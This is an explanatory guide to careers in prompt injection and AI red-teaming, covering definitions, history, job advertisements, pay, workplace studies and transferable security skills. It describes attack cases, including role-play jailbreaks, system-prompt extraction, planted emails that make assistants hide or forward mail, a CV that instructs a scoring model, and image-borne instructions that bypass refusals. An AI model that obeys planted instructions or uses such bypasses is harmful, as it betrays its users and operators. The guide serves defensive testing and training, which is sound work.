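# Building a career in prompt injection and AI red-teaming: skills, practice and training

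## What prompt injection and AI red-teaming are

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker supplies text that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. AI red-teaming is authorised adversarial testing of an AI system to find failures before others exploit them. Prompt injection is one of the main failures testers look for, but they also look for others, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

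A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, a small piece at a time. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Developers can also build agents by connecting a model to tools that let it send email, run code or use a browser. These tools make attacks more dangerous, because a manipulated agent may forward a private file as well as produce bad text.

### One stream of text

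When a user asks an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, the model receives text from several authors. The developer has written the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. The user has typed a request. The application fetches the emails, some from colleagues and some from strangers, and joins them with the system prompt and the request into a single sequence called the context. The model computes its reply from the whole context.

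Developers try to mark the parts of a model's input by labelling the system prompt, wrapping outside text in tags and adding warnings about instructions from third parties. They also train models to give some sources priority over others. But the labels, tags and warnings are only more text in the same sequence. A model usually follows them because training made that likely, and nothing in the software forces it to. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces indirect attacks to this merging of the data and instruction channels. It finds that current defences do not give full protection, and suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted input.

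Database programmers solved a similar problem by passing commands and data separately. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent in language models. One version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, already accepted an instruction and an input as separate fields, but attacks placed in the input field still worked. In April 2023, Willison added that the fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

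Even a clean separation would leave some cases open, because the same sentence can be an attack or a proper request depending on what the user wanted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The assistant should treat that instruction as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The sender matters too, since an emailed request for confidential business details may be routine from a colleague and hostile from a stranger. A filter that examines only the sentence cannot tell these cases apart.

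### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

The main types of attack differ in who supplies the text and who suffers.

**Example – A user coaxes a chatbot into forbidden content**

A public chatbot declines a user's request for material that its developer trained it to refuse. The user tries again with a role-play scenario, and the chatbot complies.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker. The victims are the developer, whose restriction failed, and anyone the user later harms with the content.

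**Example – A user extracts a hidden system prompt**

A company gives its customer-service chatbot a confidential system prompt. A user types a message that leads the chatbot to print the prompt in full.

This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types text to the model that overrides higher-priority instructions. The company is the victim. Vassilev and colleagues note that a system prompt can be a commercial secret, and they cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some pairings of model and dataset.

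**Example – A planted email hides an urgent message**

A stranger emails an office worker whose AI assistant manages the inbox. The email contains an instruction for the assistant to mark another, urgent message as read. When the worker asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the stranger's email with the rest and follows the instruction, so the urgent message disappears from the unread list.

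This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in an email, web page, file or tool output that the model later reads, and never needs access to the assistant. The worker, who made an ordinary request, is the victim. Vassilev and colleagues also classify an attack as indirect when a third party mounts it, and they note that the harm often falls on the system's own user.

Chang and colleagues classify indirect injections along nine dimensions, including whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the planted text, whether the attacker splits the attack across several inputs, and whether it takes effect only under a specified condition. Another dimension is whether the attack alters the agent itself. If an assistant saves a malicious rule from an untrusted document to its long-term memory, it may treat the rule as trusted guidance in a later session.

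Published definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking differ. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for attacks by the system's main user, and place both jailbreaks and direct injection under that heading. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes a jailbreak, which presents a malicious request as a harmless one, from an injection, which presents user input as a system-level instruction. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, covers any prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes most jailbreaks. The techniques also overlap, since an attacker can put a jailbreak inside a planted document. A tester who records who supplied the text, by what route, and whom it harmed will be understood under any of these definitions.

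### Where the terms came from

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published several examples against GPT-3. The first was a prompt to translate English text into French, where the text itself contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when a longer prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison took the name from SQL injection, a long-established attack on databases. That week, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to reveal its instructions and post absurd threats. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat older exploits but had no reliable defence against prompt injection.

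Academic researchers were studying such attacks at about the same time, and Willison's first post points to a recent paper on them. That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested simple handwritten attacks on GPT-3 in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. The attacks attempted either goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with the attacker's, or prompt leaking, which exposes the application's instructions. Hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and leaking 28.6%, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Less powerful models resisted better, probably because they were worse at following instructions in general. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the explanation still matters because the ability to follow instructions is also what makes a model useful.

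In all of this work the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which someone else supplies the text, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. Hidden text on a web page, for example, influenced Bing Chat when a visitor opened it beside the page. They also noted that prompt injection requires less technical skill, machine-learning knowledge and money than earlier attacks on machine-learning models. This made it accessible to beginners in testing as well as to criminals, at least for the models of that period.

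### What AI red-teaming is

NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the system's developers. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, instead reserves the term for third-party evaluation and treats it as a subset of AI testing. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from a Georgetown University research centre, likewise calls it one phase of a broader process and warns regulators against using the term for all testing.

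**Conventional red-teaming** is older and broader than AI red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s. A modern cybersecurity red team imitates an adversary against a whole organisation. It may send deceptive emails to staff or test access to a building, and it checks whether the defenders notice and respond. AI red-teaming mostly examines a model. Majumdar and colleagues consider that focus too narrow and propose that teams question the entire system, from the first decision to build it until its retirement. NIST's wording leaves room for this change because it refers to an AI system.

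**Penetration testing** is an authorised attempt to break into software or a network. According to a comparison in the trade publication SC Media, penetration testers usually seek unauthorised access through flaws in code, while AI red-teamers seek unauthorised output or information through the model's behaviour. SC Media also notes that the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, so a tester can conclude little from one attempt. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers could hijack agents to run arbitrary code, so the comparison goes too far in claiming that AI systems offer no equivalent of gaining control of a machine. An engagement against an agent may well need both kinds of testing.

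**Benchmark evaluation** runs a prepared set of cases against each model in the same way, so that the scores are comparable. Some vocabulary for measurement belongs here:

- An attempt is one try of one attack against one model in one scenario.
- The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded.
- The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under a stated rule for what counts as success.
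- A static attack stays as its author wrote it, whereas a tester revises an adaptive attack after seeing how the target responds.
- Transfer is the success of an attack, found on one model or scenario, against another.

Red-teamers can adapt their attacks, while benchmarks typically use a fixed set that can miss a great deal. Chang and colleagues examined nine prompt-injection benchmarks and found that most covered only a small part of the range of attacks. Even combined, the nine left 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties untested. When the researchers generated targeted variants of 40 existing cases, they found some successful attacks that the original cases had not revealed. A low score may therefore mean that a system is robust, or that the benchmark lacked an attack that would have worked.

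Permission separates all of this testing from crime. A tester works within a scope, which is the set of systems, actions and dates that the permission covers. Outsiders can get permission through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for vulnerability reports under published rules. Beginners more often start with a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), in which players solve set challenges and prove each solution with a secret string or an automatic check.

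### Testing a product's security and testing a model's behaviour

AI red-teaming has two branches, and the same job title can refer to either. The security branch tests whether an attacker can make a product act against its user or operator, for instance by leaking a document or blocking a service. The planted email and the stolen system prompt are examples. The harmful-behaviour branch tests whether a model will produce dangerous or discriminatory material, even if no computer system has been breached. The role-play attack on the chatbot is an example.

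Vassilev and colleagues' list of attacker objectives shows how the second branch joined the first. Three of the objectives, against availability, integrity and privacy, also apply to older AI systems. For generative AI they add a fourth, misuse enablement, which means deliberately getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. US policy also covered harmful behaviour early on. The definition of red-teaming in President Biden's executive order on AI, reproduced in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), gives harmful or discriminatory outputs as examples of the flaws to find.

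The branches require different knowledge. A security tester needs to understand what the product can access and whom it trusts. Someone testing for harmful behaviour needs to recognise harm in context, and Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red-teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. They add that prolonged exposure to harmful content can injure the testers.

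### Shared reference works

Practitioners in both branches use a few public catalogues to describe their findings. NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues whose current edition dates from March 2025, defines attacks on AI systems and the known mitigations. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, now at version 2026.07. It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue for cybersecurity. OWASP (2026), an open community of security practitioners, ranks the most serious risks to software that uses large language models in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, dated 3 August 2026.

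Prompt injection ranks first in the OWASP list, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP drew on thousands of real incidents for this edition, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners are more concerned about prompt injection than the recorded cases would suggest, while their concern about sensitive information disclosure closely matches the recorded cases. The top ranking therefore reflects expert judgement more than the number of recorded incidents. That number may also be low because, when an agent with too many permissions follows a planted instruction, whoever records the incident could reasonably file it under excessive agency.

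## The jobs and what employers ask for

Employers advertise AI red-teaming jobs under several titles, so the most informative part of an advertisement is what the person has to deliver. This may be an assessment of a model's risks, a repaired product, a client report, research or a batch of successful attacks.

### Five kinds of work

A staff red-teamer at an AI developer assesses risks so that colleagues can decide what to fix before or after a release. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* post concentrates on cyber risks. The specialist has to find out what the company's models can do for a real attacker and whether the safeguards hold against skilled opponents. That includes judging whether a failed test matters in practice, given what attackers can already get elsewhere. Prompt injection takes up only part of the time, so someone who mainly wants to hijack agents may prefer another post. Anthropic's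 *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) covers a wider range of abuse, including payment fraud and coordinated manipulation of accounts. In 2026, Microsoft advertised for a security researcher on its AI Red Team, which works in short sprints on models and Copilot products before launch.

Product-security testers deliver mitigations. Microsoft's *Principal AI Security Researcher* (2026) works on a purple team, which combines attack and defence. The researcher attacks AI systems using direct and indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in images and audio, and abuse of agents' tools. Product teams then use the findings to improve filters, system prompts and detection rules. This post lists prompt-injection work in more detail than any other described here.

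Consultants assess systems for clients, and the three posts described here are all senior. The security firm Trail of Bits sought a senior engineer to examine clients' agents, develop new injection techniques and write threat models, which set out who might attack a system and how. Evolve Security's *Senior Application Security Tester & AI Red Team Subject Matter Expert* combines penetration tests for clients with building the firm's AI red-team practice, and typically calls for five to eight or more years in offensive security. C-Serv's *AI Security Consultant* (2026) role involves testing systems in live use and then explaining the findings to executives, which the company calls "the harder part".

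Evaluators work for public institutes and private testing firms. Researchers on the UK AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* attack the safeguards of frontier models (the most capable ones) and develop automated attacks. They share their findings with developers and governments, and also publish research. Testing firms deliver test suites and vulnerability reports to their clients. At 10a Labs, the *AI Red Teamer, Cyber* tests AI systems and the infrastructure around them, while the general *AI Red Teamer* writes multilingual prompts and jailbreaks for language, image and video models.

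Hourly contractors mostly produce attacks and a record of what happened. Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer* is a remote role of at least 30 hours a week, working on products from leading AI developers. Handshake's *AI Red Teamer (LLM Generalist)* role covers topics including prompt injection, child safety, self-harm and chemical weapons.

### Six advertisements compared

| Employer and post | Main tasks | Required background | Required evidence | Stated pay |
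|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Red Team Specialist (Cyber) | Evaluate cyber capabilities and safeguards; test agents for hijacking; help with bug bounty reports | Depth in cybersecurity or model evaluation, and working knowledge of the other; coding | No particular form | $198,000–320,000 plus equity |
| Anthropic, Red Team Engineer | Imitate real attackers across products; automate tests; help measure detection | Security testing, especially of web applications; jailbreaking; prompt injection against agents; automation | Record of finding new attacks; public work such as vulnerability records, blog posts or bug bounty reports | $320,000–405,000 |
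| AI Security Institute, Misuse Red Team | Build automated attacks; study data poisoning; report on safeguards | Hands-on research with language models; research code | Peer-reviewed publications at leading venues | £65,000–145,000 |
| Microsoft, Security Researcher, AI Red Team | Find security and safety failures before launch; coach developers on fixes | Bachelor's degree and two years' related experience, a higher degree with less, or equivalent | No particular form | $102,100–202,200; more in San Francisco and New York |
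| 10a Labs, AI Red Teamer, Cyber | Plan and run assessments; write attack prompts; document risks | Two to five years' experience; degree or equivalent; security tools; Linux; scripting | Record of completing complex projects | $100,000–120,000 plus bonus |
| Trajectory Labs, AI Red Teamer | Red-team AI developers' products | Python; command line and git; independent work | Successful jailbreaks of frontier models | "Competitive" |

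Five of the six employers ask for coding skills, and the sixth, Microsoft, lists familiarity with a programming language as a preference. The level ranges from comfortable scripting at Trajectory Labs to documented machine-learning research code at the AI Security Institute. Communication is the next most common requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and 10a Labs name it as a qualification, and the Microsoft and AI Security Institute jobs involve explaining findings to the people who must act on them.

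Employers differ on whether candidates need security experience. Anthropic and 10a Labs require it, OpenAI accepts depth in model evaluation instead, and the AI Security Institute and Trajectory Labs treat it as an advantage. Microsoft's advertisement is inconsistent. Microsoft asks for demonstrated experience in cybersecurity and in testing agents, but a background in statistics or predictive analytics could satisfy the formal minimum. It also says candidates need no prior knowledge of generative AI and invites red teamers who want to "break into the AI field", so a penetration tester without AI experience has good reason to apply.

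Only Anthropic and Trajectory Labs require applicants to have already broken AI models. 10a Labs prefers familiarity with prompt injection and jailbreaks but doesn't require it. Microsoft lists all AI experience as preferred for its principal researcher, even though that person would spend much of the job on prompt injection. A recruiter with many applicants will probably still use those preferences to choose between them.

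Only Anthropic requires a public body of work, only the AI Security Institute looks for peer-reviewed papers, and only 10a Labs asks for familiarity with security monitoring platforms. None of the six employers requires a security certificate, although Microsoft and 10a Labs both list the OSCP, a penetration-testing qualification, as preferred.

Six advertisements cannot represent the whole market, and each describes the candidate an employer hopes for. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. The AI Security Institute lists examples of relevant expertise and does not expect any one applicant to have them all.

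Requirements can also change quickly. In late 2025, Trajectory Labs' listing for *AI Red Teamer (Contract)* required a demonstrated ability to break or secure AI systems, and valued successful jailbreaks, published research and bug bounty findings. The 2026 version requires successful jailbreaks and Python. Its valued extras now include jailbreaking competitions and skill with AI coding agents instead of research and bug bounties.

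### Pay

Pay varies widely between jobs with similar titles. Anthropic's salary range starts where OpenAI's ends, and both companies pay far more than the testing firms. At 10a Labs, the general red-teamer earns $70,000–90,000 and the cyber specialist earns $100,000–120,000, though both jobs ask for similar years of experience. The general job requires a second language and basic Python.

The AI Security Institute's advertised salaries combine base pay with a technical allowance. At the lowest advertised level, £65,000–75,000, base pay is £39,850. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay.

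Hourly rates vary even more:

- Trajectory Labs offered $50–80 in late 2025 but gives no figure in its 2026 advertisement.
- Mercor's *AI Red Team Security Engineer* contract offers $50 to people in the United States and Japan. In Mercor's *AI Red Team Specialist* terms, pay depends on the project, the customer and the category of content.
- Handshake lists $32–95, presumably per hour.
- OpenTrain AI's *AI Safety Red Team Expert* (2026) offers $48–62 to native speakers of English and Danish. For similar work in English and Odia, an Indian language, OpenTrain AI listed $20–22 in the same month.

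A contractor's earnings depend on the length of the contract as much as the rate. The late-2025 work at Trajectory Labs was full-time for two months, according to an AI-generated summary on a jobs board. At 40 hours a week, a contractor would earn roughly $17,000–28,000 and would need six such contracts to fill a year. Permanent staff at the same company can earn much more. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists the company's Head of Evaluations, who reviews red-team submissions and designs the tests, at $200,000–400,000.

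Salary figures from course sellers are marketing and are best checked against the job advertisement they came from. Exame's *O que faz um red teamer de IA?* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, gives only Anthropic's salary range, and places it between promotions for an AI course that the magazine runs with a partner. The journalist warns that the range is not an average and that the post requires previous security experience. Without that warning, a beginner could easily mistake the pay for one demanding job in the United States for the going rate.

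### Interviews, and the case for hiring on one strength

Few people have long experience in both security and machine learning. In *AI Security Interviews*, Joe Lucas, who comes from the offensive side of AI security, advises both employers and candidates. He mainly recommends that employers hire someone with one of the two strengths and teach the other. A company with excellent machine-learning staff but little security expertise can accept a candidate whose machine learning is weak, because colleagues can teach it. A security firm without much AI depth should hire someone strong in machine learning and teach them security. Lucas adds that the employer needs a plan for mentoring and may have to look for mentors at other companies with established AI red teams.

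OpenAI requires depth in one field and fluency in the other, which is close to this advice. The Alan Turing Institute's advertisement for an offensive security researcher is also close, asking for a strong foundation in security, a working understanding of AI and an appetite to learn more on the job. Anthropic requires experience in both fields from the start. Evolve Security does too, and by Lucas's argument it has better reason to, because its recruit has to build the practice and may have nobody there to learn from. If Lucas is right, a security professional is better off with an employer that already has machine-learning specialists, such as Microsoft's AI Red Team.

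Lucas also wants interviewers to decide what they are hiring for. An AI system can fail on correctness, fairness, safety or security, among other things, and a good candidate for fairness work may have few of the skills that security work needs. He would test how people reason, because tools change fast and seldom fit the task exactly. He suggests asking questions about machine learning instead of standard programming puzzles. An interviewer once asked him about data loaders in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Data loaders feed training data to a model in batches. They discussed the shape, batching and shuffling of the data, and could have gone on to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

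Lucas recommends that candidates look beyond prompts and learn the attack taxonomies and tools that existed before large language models. He then suggests building and deploying a few small AI applications, such as a chatbot that searches documents or an image classifier. The applications need not perform well, and candidates can learn where the security boundaries lie by making one deliberately vulnerable. He also suggests capture-the-flag contests, bug bounties and, for security people with little machine learning work to show, Kaggle's model-building competitions. Candidates can discuss any of this work in interviews. His advice is based on personal experience, and he offers no data on which candidates employers hired.

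The selection process differs between employers. Applicants to Trajectory Labs play a game in which they jailbreak a frontier model and then talk to the founders for 30 minutes. Mercor uses an AI interview based on the applicant's CV. The AI Security Institute's stages can include a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. Successful candidates must also pass security clearance.

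### Red teams inside organisations

Job advertisements tend to present red-teaming as work whose findings lead directly to improvements, but Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found a good deal of resistance. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, outsourced testers and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience. The researchers excluded people whose testing did not concern harm to users, so the study is more useful on harmful content than on product security.

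Timing caused much of the trouble. Eleven participants described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One outsourced tester recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team reached the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders could not fix the flaw.

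Other teams had little freedom to look for new problems. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company was content to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst. Close contact with developers could also narrow a tester's ideas. One researcher thought that red-teamers who knew how colleagues had trained a model would let that knowledge guide their search and miss other faults.

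The red-teamers often had less standing than the people whose work they tested. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and in another case the whole red team was four part-time interns. One woman reported that managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to leave. Her account covers one workplace, and only two of the 17 participants were women, so it can't establish how common this is.

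The same caution applies to the whole study, which covers one country and recruited partly through participants' contacts. But late testing also happens outside China. Microsoft, for example, describes its team as working before launch. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, while changes are still easy to make. Candidates can ask employers when testers first see a product, whether a finding has ever delayed a release, and who has the authority to stop a test.

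### Distressing material and insecure contracts

Most companies in those interviews offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on one another or kept quiet. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this is a failure of workplace safety. They conducted no interviews of their own and based their argument on earlier research and analogy with four other professions.

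The central idea is that red-teamers do more than look at harmful material. A content moderator reviews what other people have made, whereas a red-teamer may have to imitate a white supremacist, for example, in order to draw racist text out of a model. The tester then documents the result and starts again. Pendse and colleagues match each part of this work with a profession that has experience of it:

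- actors, who play malicious characters
- mental health professionals, who have to come to terms with their own part in possible harm
- conflict photographers, who document terrible events
- content moderators, who review disturbing material over and over.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from situations quite unlike red-teaming. Studies of soldiers who killed in war, for instance, concern real victims, whereas a red-teamer knows that the exchange is simulated. In a more similar experiment, volunteers who gave electric shocks to a virtual person showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The response was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, which is how people usually test a language model.

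Direct evidence of how the work affects red-teamers is mixed. Pendse and colleagues cite an interview study by Zhang and others that found guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, the lasting shame that can follow acting against one's own moral beliefs. Pendse and colleagues also report that participants in a red-teaming study at Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. The risk of harm probably depends on the material, so someone who tests whether an email agent leaks files would face less of it than a generalist who covers child safety and self-harm.

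Contract terms can make the harm worse. Many red-teamers are not employees of the companies whose models they test, so they may lack benefits that would pay for treatment. Companies also encourage or require them to keep their findings confidential, which limits whom they can talk to and what recognition they receive. Confidentiality also hurts their careers, because contractors who are not allowed to publish their work cannot count it towards the public record that Anthropic requires.

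Pendse and colleagues propose safeguards for both workers and organisations, adapted from the four professions. Workers need ways to protect themselves now because institutions reform slowly, but the main duty falls on the organisations that run or sponsor the testing. These organisations should treat psychological harm like any other occupational hazard, identifying it in advance and reducing it as far as possible. OpenAI's account of its external red-teaming already recognises the need for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, and Anthropic's researchers measured testers' wellbeing during their study.

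None of the six advertisements in the table mentions support for people who work with distressing material, though 10a Labs offers health insurance. Before signing, applicants should ask which categories of content the work includes, whether testers can decline some of them, and who pays for counselling. Contractors should also ask what they may publish afterwards.

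## Which security skills carry over and what must be added

A security tester who moves into AI red-teaming already has many of the skills the work requires. Tracing what a system can reach and working out what an attacker would gain from it is much the same with or without a language model. The tester mainly needs to learn how models behave, including why a model follows a planted instruction in one attempt and ignores it in the next.

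### A worked example

**Example – An email assistant that can send messages**

A company connects an AI assistant to its employees' mailboxes. The assistant can read all of an employee's mail and send messages to any address without asking first. Its answers appear in a web page. A stranger sends an employee an email containing an instruction for the assistant to forward a recent invoice to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant sometimes forwards the invoice too.

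A web tester would find several faults here without studying the model. The assistant has more permissions than it needs, since summarising new mail does not require reading the whole mailbox or writing to strangers. Nobody has to approve outgoing messages. The application may also handle the assistant's answers unsafely. If the web page treats an answer as trusted code, text from the stranger's email could run in the employee's browser, a long-established flaw called cross-site scripting. If the page loads remote images automatically, an answer could make the browser send private information to an outside server in an image's address.

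The tester can show all of this without a successful prompt injection. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, advises that anyone who gives a model untrusted input must assume it can produce any output. A tester can therefore replace the model with a stand-in that returns text the tester chooses, and see what the application does with it. If that text makes the application send an invoice to a stranger, a manipulated model can do the same.

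Other questions do require knowledge of the model. The tester needs to know how often the assistant follows the planted instruction, and whether that depends on the wording of the email, the employee's request or the amount of other mail in the context. If the assistant ignores the instruction, its training may have made it resist, or it may have missed one sentence among forty emails. A single attempt is not enough to answer these questions. If the attack works one time in twenty, a tester who sends the email once has a 95% chance of seeing an ordinary summary and recording a pass. Even 20 independent attempts would reveal the problem only 64% of the time.

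The company needs both sets of findings, because the model tests show how likely the attack is to succeed and the permissions determine how much damage it can do. The company could stop the assistant from sending mail, or let it only prepare drafts for the employee to approve. Either change would limit the damage even if the attack fooled the model as often as before, although approval only helps if employees read the drafts.

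### The comparison with SQL injection

A web tester may ask why the company doesn't fix the model itself, because SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name, has a dependable fix. The attack works on websites that build a database command by joining their own text to something a visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of a command, the database may run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the command with a gap in it, and the database works out the command's structure before anything fills the gap. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value.

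David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He published the article after noticing that many colleagues with web security experience misunderstood prompt injection as a form of SQL injection. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This resembles SQL injection in that the model treats data as an instruction, but a language model has no parser to separate the recruiter's question from the candidate's CV.

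The NCSC has become more pessimistic about prompt injection. Two years earlier, it had said it might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

David C concludes from how current models work that there is a good chance developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite supporting theoretical and experimental work, which found that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. An attacker would still have to find that prompt and get it into the model's input, so the result does not show that every attack is practical.

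Developers can put the separation outside the model, which is the best reply to David C and something he recommends himself. Ordinary code can limit what a system does, whatever the model produces. He quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger is not allowed to send mail from the employee's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be allowed to either. This gives the tester a firm boundary to check, but it also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer answer strangers by itself, which may be why the company bought it.

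David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can usually repair a conventional one, but he thinks a language model will always be open to confusion, so developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. A web tester can close a SQL injection finding once the developer has parameterised the query, but a prompt injection finding leaves some risk that somebody has to accept.

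The history of SQL injection is still a useful warning. Attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were core to many websites but few sites had protected themselves, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, a memory flaw common in the early 2000s that layered defences and safer design have since largely contained. David C would probably reject that comparison too, because he lists buffer overflows among the flaws where a system can enforce the separation between data and instructions.

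### Five skills and the habits that mislead

**Threat modelling** needs the least adjustment. Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the real-world harm that could occur and work backwards to the routes an attacker might take. They describe each case by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact, and match the techniques to MITRE's catalogues where possible. The list of entry points must expand to include every email, document and web page the model reads. The actor may also mean no harm. Microsoft's team has played distressed users talking to a chatbot, because a bad reply could hurt such a person. The old habit of placing the trust boundary at the login page is misleading, because the employee in the example logged in properly and the stranger's text still entered the session.

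**Web and API testing** remains valuable because AI products contain a lot of ordinary software, including APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Microsoft's team examined an application that used generative AI to process video and found a flaw that could be discovered and fixed without any knowledge of the model. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could upload a malicious file that made the server send requests to internal systems, a known flaw called server-side request forgery. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

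Web testers have to change how they repeat tests. A conventional vulnerability usually behaves the same way each time, and its severity is fairly easy to judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a prompt produces harmful content, the tester may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. Running a list of known attacks once is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure, and so is rerunning the same list after a fix. A filter that blocks a familiar phrase will pass the second run, but David C points out that attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

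**Access control** determines much of the damage an attack can do. Testers should still look for excess permissions and check that the server enforces the rules. However, a standard check only tests whether the user has permission. The request in the email example would pass, because the employee may send invoices to anyone and the assistant acts with the employee's authority. The tester also has to find out whose text led to the request. Another common mistake is to treat a rule in the system prompt, such as an instruction never to email outsiders, as an access control. An access control has to work every time, and a model may not always follow its system prompt.

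**Social engineering**, the manipulation of people into giving access or information, resembles some model testing. Joey Melo, a former penetration tester profiled below, first finds out what a chatbot thinks its job is and how it responds to sensitive subjects. He then changes the context of a request to see whether the response changes. In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, he describes a long process of trial and error. Social engineers will recognise the preparation and the use of a pretext.

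Models differ from people in important ways, though. A person may grow suspicious after the second strange phone call, but a tester can often start a fresh conversation with a model hundreds of times. Models may also respond to encoded or misspelt text that would only puzzle a person. An appeal to sympathy may work because it makes the prompt longer, or because it moves the request away from wording the developer trained the model to refuse, so its success doesn't show that the model had a human motive such as pity. A tester can check these explanations by changing one feature at a time and repeating each version.

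**Exploit chaining** means combining several weaknesses into one attack. In one operation, Microsoft's team used prompt injections in a less common language to identify internal functions, then used a planted instruction to generate a script that ran those functions. Executing the script let the team extract private user data. The attack needed both the model and the software around it. Unlike the steps in a conventional chain, some of these steps work only part of the time. If three independent steps succeed in 50%, 40% and 90% of attempts, the whole chain succeeds in 18%. A tester used to reliable exploits might dismiss that as too weak to report, but it is still useful to an attacker who can easily retry.

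David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so he recommends logging failed tool and API calls, which could reveal the attack early. Penetration testers who have worked with monitoring teams can check whether anyone would notice the attempts.

### Simple attacks and ordinary flaws

Microsoft's experience also suggests that newcomers should learn basic attacks first. Its AI Red Team, established in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as methods that calculate an attack from a model's internals, and sometimes better.

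In one case, a model that could read images usually refused to produce illegal content when the team asked in text, but often complied when the team put the instructions in an image. The developer had trained the model to resist harmful requests better in text than in images. The team found this through systematic comparison and didn't need advanced mathematics.

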